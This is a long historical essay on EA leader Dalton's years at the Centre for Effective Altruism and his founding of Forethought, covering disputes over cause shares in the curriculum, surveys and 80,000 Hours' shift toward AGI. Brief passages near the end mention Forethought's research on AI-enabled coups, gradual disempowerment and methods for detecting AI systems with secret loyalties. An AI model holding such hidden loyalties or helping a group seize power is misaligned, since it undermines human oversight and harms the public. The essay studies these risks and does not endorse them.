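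The critic disputed how Gertler had classified the first three parts. Much of their required reading is about general ideas, such as the need for triage, and could lead a reader to any cause, whereas the required reading on longtermism and existential risk argues for those causes specifically. Gertler answered that the general essays take most of their examples from near-term causes, and that participants in the two fellowships he had led spent the first three weeks talking almost entirely about such causes. His evidence comes from only two groups, but it bears on what readers took from the material, which a count of sections does not measure.

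Dalton had said that the introductory curriculum was consistent with 70–80%, but neither count of sections is that high. Plant's count gives 60%, and Gertler's gives 57% if the neutral part is left out. Reaching Dalton's range requires siding with the critic and treating some of the early material as belonging to no cause.

Gertler fully accepted the critic's point that the required readings never addressed what the critic called the most frequent objection to longtermism, that the far future is very hard to influence. Both of Gertler's groups had raised the objection in discussion, so he had not noticed that it was missing from the book. The critic conceded that the consultation had been better than it had seemed.

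Dalton agreed with Plant that the curriculum should include criticism of longtermism. He suggested three examples and asked readers for the best ones. Plant replied that strong, readable critiques were in short supply and that only one of Dalton's three would suit beginners. One of the others was by a longtermist who argued for longtermist projects other than preventing extinction. Written criticism may have been scarce because people who disagree tend to leave, or because few people had yet taken the trouble to write any.

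### From 70–80% to about half

Dalton later withdrew his figure. After more research and conversations, he thought 60% was "closer to the right skew", though he said he still endorsed the rest of his comment. In October 2022 he published *Moderation and Content*, a policy on the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) website that gives a lower figure for existential risk alone. In the current version, about a third of CEA's introductory material covers general principles, and roughly half of the rest, or a third of the total, covers existential risk. The two figures are compatible because the policy puts broader longtermist work under "other causes".

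| Share of cause-specific content | Existential risk | Global development | Animal welfare | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory material | 50% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences, 2022 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| EA Global main stages, 2023 | 64% | 21% | 15% | none given |

The policy includes two reasons for giving existential risk more of the content. Harder subjects need more room, as Dalton argued in 2018 when defending the AI articles, and people heavily involved in EA would on average give existential risk more than half of the movement's future resources. But the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also reasoned that if 80% of the content dealt with one area, readers might take it as the preferred answer however carefully the editors framed it, so CEA moved some content away from existential risk. Dalton's critics had said much the same about the 2018 Handbook,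 and the point counts against the top of the range he had defended in May.

CEA also concedes in the policy that experts may be people who like esoteric conclusions, and that the most engaged members are partly those who agreed with EA's current ideas to begin with. CEA took some comfort in how these groups' views seemed to converge. But if hiring and departures push each group's views in the same direction, their agreement adds little evidence for those views.

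Few readers seem to have noticed the page. Dalton (2023) posted a link to it on the Forum that June, in *CEA's Approach to Moderation and Content Curation*, after hearing that people wanted CEA to state its approach publicly. He blamed himself for not publicising it earlier and was not sure he had handled the subject well. He still accepted the duty to be representative that he had described in 2022, writing that anything with "effective altruism" in its name should try to represent what effective altruism thinks. But he added that effective altruism "doesn't think anything", because the people who identify with it all think different things.

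CEA has since been able to use surveys from the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting. These differ from the survey Dalton described because the organisers choose who attends. Robinson worried that results favouring existential risk could lead to more invitations for people who work on it, who would then answer the next survey. He was ambivalent about deferring to experts at all, but did not think CEA needed to settle that question, because its staff's opinions and its main funder's priorities also favoured existential risk. Dalton, by contrast, had wanted the survey so that CEA would not have to rely on its staff's opinions.

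## From CEA to Forethought

### The resignation and the search for a successor

In his resignation statement, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published in February 2023, Dalton said he was leaving because his job had changed in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. Until then he had been building a team and a product, which he loved. Now he was dealing with journalists, stakeholders and lawyers at unpredictable hours while CEA's strategy was uncertain, and he thought he was less good at that kind of work. He now leads research on advanced AI, but he did not mention AI in the statement.

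He planned to stay on as an adviser and help find a successor. The boards of Effective Ventures, CEA's parent organisation, appointed him to a search committee with Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy and Michelle Hutchinson of 80,000 Hours. That April, Zabel, Dalton and Hutchinson, in *Suggest candidates for CEA's next Executive Director*, wrote that they were enthusiastic about candidates who wanted to change CEA significantly. They gave five examples:

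- closing programmes, spinning them off or starting new ones
- focusing on specific causes, or on promoting general EA principles
- building something more like a mass movement, or becoming more selective
- making significant changes to the staff
- changing CEA's name

AI was not on the list, although a candidate who wanted to turn CEA into an AI organisation would have fitted the second item. The committee also said that community building for single causes might do more good than CEA's existing work. Under Dalton, CEA had listed this among the things it was not focusing on. But the committee put general principles in the same item and also welcomed candidates who would change little, so the notice is evidence of openness rather than a preference for AI. Its three advisers were a grantmaker with a background in global health, CEA's head of people operations, and an executive from outside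 EA who favoured a principles-first approach.

One reader wanted the community to have a chance to comment before CEA committed to a new strategy. Dalton replied that the committee had considered asking candidates to post their plans on the Forum, perhaps anonymously, but that its members disagreed about whether this made sense. At the end of August the committee was still keeping the leading candidates' plans private.

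By then it had received more than 400 nominations, contacted over 150 people, spoken to about 60 and received over 25 applications. Around 20 applicants drafted a strategy for CEA. Some proposed fairly radical changes, and about half stayed close to what CEA was already doing.

The committee chose Zachary Robinson, who was running Effective Ventures' American arm and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. One critic called the search a bureaucratic charade that had ended with the most obvious insider. Dalton had already conceded to another reader that Robinson was among the five to ten people the committee found most promising at the start, and that it had spent too much time on the process. When the Effective Ventures boards announced the appointment in December 2023, ten months after Dalton resigned, he said he would take a break before exploring his next career steps. He had not announced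 any plan to work on AI.

### How EA and AI safety should relate

While the search was going on, CEA organised the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, held that September in the San Francisco Bay Area for people who work on EA as a whole. Dalton and others advised the organisers on strategy. The organisers surveyed invitees beforehand, and 41 of 45 replied. Dalton was invited, but the organisers published only averages and summaries, so his views cannot be identified from the results.

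Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), which makes 4 the midpoint.

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| AI safety work should include many more people who are not into EA | 5.7 |
| Most EA outreach should discuss AI safety as a cause | 5.6 |
| Most AI safety outreach should neither present EA ideas nor assume EA frameworks | 5.4 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety student groups | 5.4 |
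| EA should focus more on building particular fields than on building EA | 4.7 |
| Some EA principles should become a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 |
| EA should promote AI safety more than its other ideas | 4.5 |
| Conferences on specific causes should replace the general EA Global series | 3.1 |

The respondents thought that people who come to EA should hear about AI, but that people who come to AI safety need not hear about EA. This leaves room for a principles-first CEA, as long as somebody else recruits for AI safety. The respondents were divided, though, on how much prominence EA should give AI among its own causes.

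They also said how EA should divide its resources over the next five years. On average they gave 46.6% to reducing existential risk from AI, 13.8% to people alive in the near term and 12.1% to animals. All work on existential risk came to 65.4%, and other ways of improving the long-term future added 8.8%. The total of about 74% is within the 70–80% range that Dalton had proposed in 2022 and later lowered. It supports that range only weakly, because people answered quickly and the organisers did not consider the group expert in cause prioritisation.

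### Forethought

Dalton started Forethought in mid-2024 with three co-founders: William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism; Tom Davidson, who had written reports on the future of AI at Open Philanthropy; and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. They took over the legal and administrative shell of an older organisation, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, and kept its name after considering about 500 others. According to Forethought, Dalton had already specialised in the economics of technological change during his master's degree.

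The founders announced the group in 2025. They thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person, might come soon. Their best guess was that AI would be doing most AI research in two to eight years. If AI then sped up technology more broadly, governments would have little time to decide how to control new weapons of mass destruction, who should command an automated army, or what rights to give digital beings. Much existing work on AI risk concerns alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The founders thought many of the other problems were especially neglected.

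They also thought avoiding catastrophe was too modest a goal. Most longtermist work had tried to prevent disasters such as human extinction, but a civilisation could survive and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. So Forethought also studies what a very good future might look like and how people could steer toward one.

Forethought's founders described the problems they study as large and neglected, and said research on them had been surprisingly easy to advance. Effective altruists give these same reasons for choosing any cause. The founders also compared the field to the early days of EA and said they brought principles such as impartiality and scope sensitivity to it. All four founders made this argument jointly, and Dalton does not seem to have published a personal account of why he moved to AI.

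He says little about it in his later writing either. *Do your job unreasonably well* (Dalton, 2026), a post on the management blog he runs with a colleague from 80,000 Hours, gives advice on professional development. He recalls that "learn more about AI safety" was a common goal when he worked at CEA, but that a third of the way into the quarter, people would set the reading aside for more important work. He now recommends choosing a skill that the job already requires and putting an unreasonable amount of effort into it for a few months. The anecdote suggests that knowledge of AI safety was not central to the daily work of the people who set this goal.

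A reader, JP Addison, replied that spending working hours on AI safety can be right for someone who wants to move into a different kind of work rather than improve at their current work. Dalton agreed, but thought a month or two of full-time study might be better for someone changing profession, such as a junior operations worker who wants to become an engineer. He did not say whether he had done anything similar himself.

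Forethought planned to grow slowly and hire from a handful of people with strong records on questions about AI's future. It planned to write mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government. At CEA, Dalton had wanted the number of highly engaged effective altruists to grow by about 40% a year. A small research group writing for experts needs growth much less, and it can use channels that Vaughan would have rated highly for depth.

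A small group also has fewer points of view. In October 2025, Lizka Vaintrob, in *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought (maybe)*, encouraged people to apply but worried that much of the group's work relied on a narrow cluster of ideas about AI. She thought this was partly due to deference, or adopting views because trusted people hold them. Another colleague, who had joined six weeks earlier, feared that Forethought was "a bit of an echo chamber".

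Dalton agreed that most of his colleagues held views fairly similar to those of a few well-known AI safety researchers, but thought they had reached them "mostly not via deferral". He wanted to hire people who would explore other perspectives, such as gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of society step by step as AI takes over more of its work, without a sudden revolt by machines. He also accepted that Forethought tended to judge outcomes by their effects on welfare, and said the staff often did not endorse this on reflection. He saw somewhat more variety in their training, which included history, computer science and experimental work on machine learning.

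Even if he is right about deference, their agreement may not be good evidence for their views, because the people who joined may already have held them. Dalton had accepted in 2022 that this kind of selection could bias a survey of experts. Hiring people who disagree would help, but the staff differed on how far to go. One thought it would be frustrating to work with people who reject the group's basic assumptions about AI. But MacAskill's shortlist of people he would be excited to hire included someone who does not believe in an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress once AI improves AI.

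Dalton told applicants that Forethought discusses which research matters most and that everyone there cares about having an impact. He added that Forethought might not suit people who do their best work out of pure curiosity. One colleague worried that too much emphasis on impact can kill curiosity, while others at Forethought thought the group did not emphasise impact enough.

Dalton wrote that Stefan Torges had joined Forethought to help turn papers into action, for example by persuading AI companies to adopt safeguards and developing policy ideas. He warned that this work was at an early stage and might fail. It focuses mainly on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Forethought's fundraising page, *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, lists plans for 2026 that include policy proposals and methods for checking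 whether an AI system has secret loyalties. The research plans include studying what character AI systems should have.

Forethought had raised $5.2 million in the preceding twelve months. As evidence of its influence, it said it was advising staff at leading AI companies and that 80,000 Hours had named its research as a main influence on a new ranking of the world's problems. A commenter, Serhat, answered that publications, podcast views and influence on fellow researchers do not show that anyone has reduced a risk. He or she asked what independently checkable result would show that the research was working, and what would persuade Forethought that a major part of its agenda was wrong. At CEA, too, Dalton had better figures for activity than for results. Results are even harder to measure at Forethought, because when a coup doesn't happen, there is little evidence of who prevented it.

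Serhat also criticised a paper on whether AI could rapidly improve its own software. The paper's answer depends on whether doubling research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. Progress can accelerate if it does, but slows down if the gain is smaller. The estimates for computer vision range from 0.8 to 2.4 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research effort. Because that range includes values below and above one, the estimates don't settle whether progress in that field would accelerate.

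### What others wanted EA to do about AI

Forethought did not have to decide what EA as a whole should do about AI. CEA, 80,000 Hours and MacAskill each answered that question, and Dalton does not seem to have commented publicly on any of their answers.

According to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Robinson's first major strategic decision was to recommit the organization to a principles-first approach. When he announced it in August 2024, he acknowledged that "principles-first" might mean something different to him than to his predecessor, and that longer-serving staff disagreed about what it had meant.

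His main argument was that a community organised around principles adapts better than one organised around a cause. A community focused only on making AI safe might be slow to notice the next problem, such as how to govern a world that already has AGI. People who share principles but work on different causes can also change each other's minds. Robinson used himself as an example. A friend had tried for years to interest him in AI safety and failed. Robinson later joined Open Philanthropy because he wanted to help others as much as he could, worked on global health and farm animals, and came to take AI seriously after many hours of conversation with colleagues who shared his values. His story doesn't show how many people come to AI this way, or how many would respond better to a direct appeal about it.

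Robinson thought the wider movement should both take the principles-first approach and build fields for single causes, and he did not claim that the first was much better. He also expected AI safety to keep getting more of CEA's attention than any other cause, partly because most of CEA's money came from an Open Philanthropy team concerned with emerging technology.

That expectation led to the main objection. One commenter imagined a Center for Medical Studies that gets about 80% of its money from a group interested only in cardiology. It hires cardiologists, steers students toward cardiology and devotes a whole conference to the subject. The commenter had no objection to this as long as the centre's name did not imply a balanced view of medicine. Robinson had been open about CEA's funding sources and said he wanted to diversify them, but newcomers will see the name before they read about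 the funding. CEA again ruled out becoming an AI organisation in its *Stewardship* strategy of March 2025.

80,000 Hours chose differently the same month. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) explained that companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030 and that there was still time to influence it before laws and norms were fixed. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but now it changed how it used its staff. It would keep its older articles and go on listing some jobs in other fields, but it would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. Bowerman called this a bet that might fail and acknowledged that it would leave other causes more neglected.

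Rockwell, a commenter, was excited about 80,000 Hours' new work but sad to lose the old organisation. After thirteen years, it had a reputation and an audience that no small new group could quickly replace. Rockwell also argued that if AGI was only five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. Rockwell proposed putting the AI work under a separate name, as Dalton had suggested in 2022 for a project that did not represent EA as a whole.

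Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that a second website was possible, but the harder decision was how to use its existing staff and audience. A new name would have made the site's focus clearer to readers, but would not have added people to write about other careers. Another commenter, zdgroff, opposed the shift despite working full-time on AI. About 30% of EA Survey respondents said they would not have become involved if EA had not focused on their top cause, so an organisation that covers only AI may lose people who would have come to AI later, as Robinson did. Robinson's chief of staff said CEA would help fill some of the gap.

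MacAskill (2025) wanted the movement to keep its many causes and add more. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he argued that a major part of EA's mission should be the AI transition, the period in which AI comes to match and then exceed people at most work. This included AI safety, which already had money, training programmes and very high salaries, but also problems that few people worked on, such as the welfare of AI systems, mass persuasion by AI, concentration of power and the governance of space. He suggested that these newer causes should take up 30% or more of EA's teaching material, and that about 15% of its people should work mainly on them, rising to 30% or more over time.

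He supported the principles-first approach but worried that people used it as an excuse to keep the same causes. He argued that if the world has changed dramatically, people who follow the principles should expect their priorities to change too.

MacAskill also thought that improving EA's culture had become more valuable than making EA bigger, at a time when CEA was concentrating on growth. In a footnote he gave a rough illustration using a formula from economics, V = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where V is the good that EA does, K is its money, L is its labour, and A is its culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much money matters compared with labour. If money and labour both double, V doubles, and so does the good added by a 10% improvement in A. MacAskill expected both money and labour to increase, partly because people with shares in AI companies would have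 billions of dollars to give away. The formula does not show how hard it is to improve a culture by 10%.

He then turned to students, as Dalton had in 2021. If a typical member of a university group is 20 and needs three years before contributing to AI safety, a student recruited in 2025 would start in 2028, which may be too late to help with the first very powerful systems. The newer causes would still matter after that. Dalton's deadlines had been further off, which left time for apprenticeships.

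MacAskill thanked 21 people at the end of the essay, including Dalton. Robinson was also among them, so the thanks are not evidence that Dalton agreed with the argument.

In a comment on the essay, Nick Laing objected that MacAskill had judged EA too much by its ideas. Laing argued that EA's charities and campaigns were making good progress without a new intellectual breakthrough, and that people who had spent years becoming useful in one field should not rush to another. MacAskill replied that he was not assessing the whole movement, but that it would be very surprising if such rapid change left the right priorities unchanged.

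Wei Dai raised a more serious difficulty, which is that some of these problems may have no solution in the time available. For example, people may need to understand consciousness before they can know what AI systems are owed, and philosophers have not yet explained it. Dai thought that at least one of the problems probably could not be solved without pausing AI development for decades. Members of a movement built to solve these problems would have jobs and status that depended on having answers, so they might resist the conclusion that the world should pause AI development.

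The same danger applies to Forethought, which works on several of these problems. Its staff disagree about whether to pause AI, according to a comment MacAskill left under Lizka's post. That makes the group less likely to overlook the option, but its researchers would still have to be willing to say that a problem they are paid to work on can't be solved in time.
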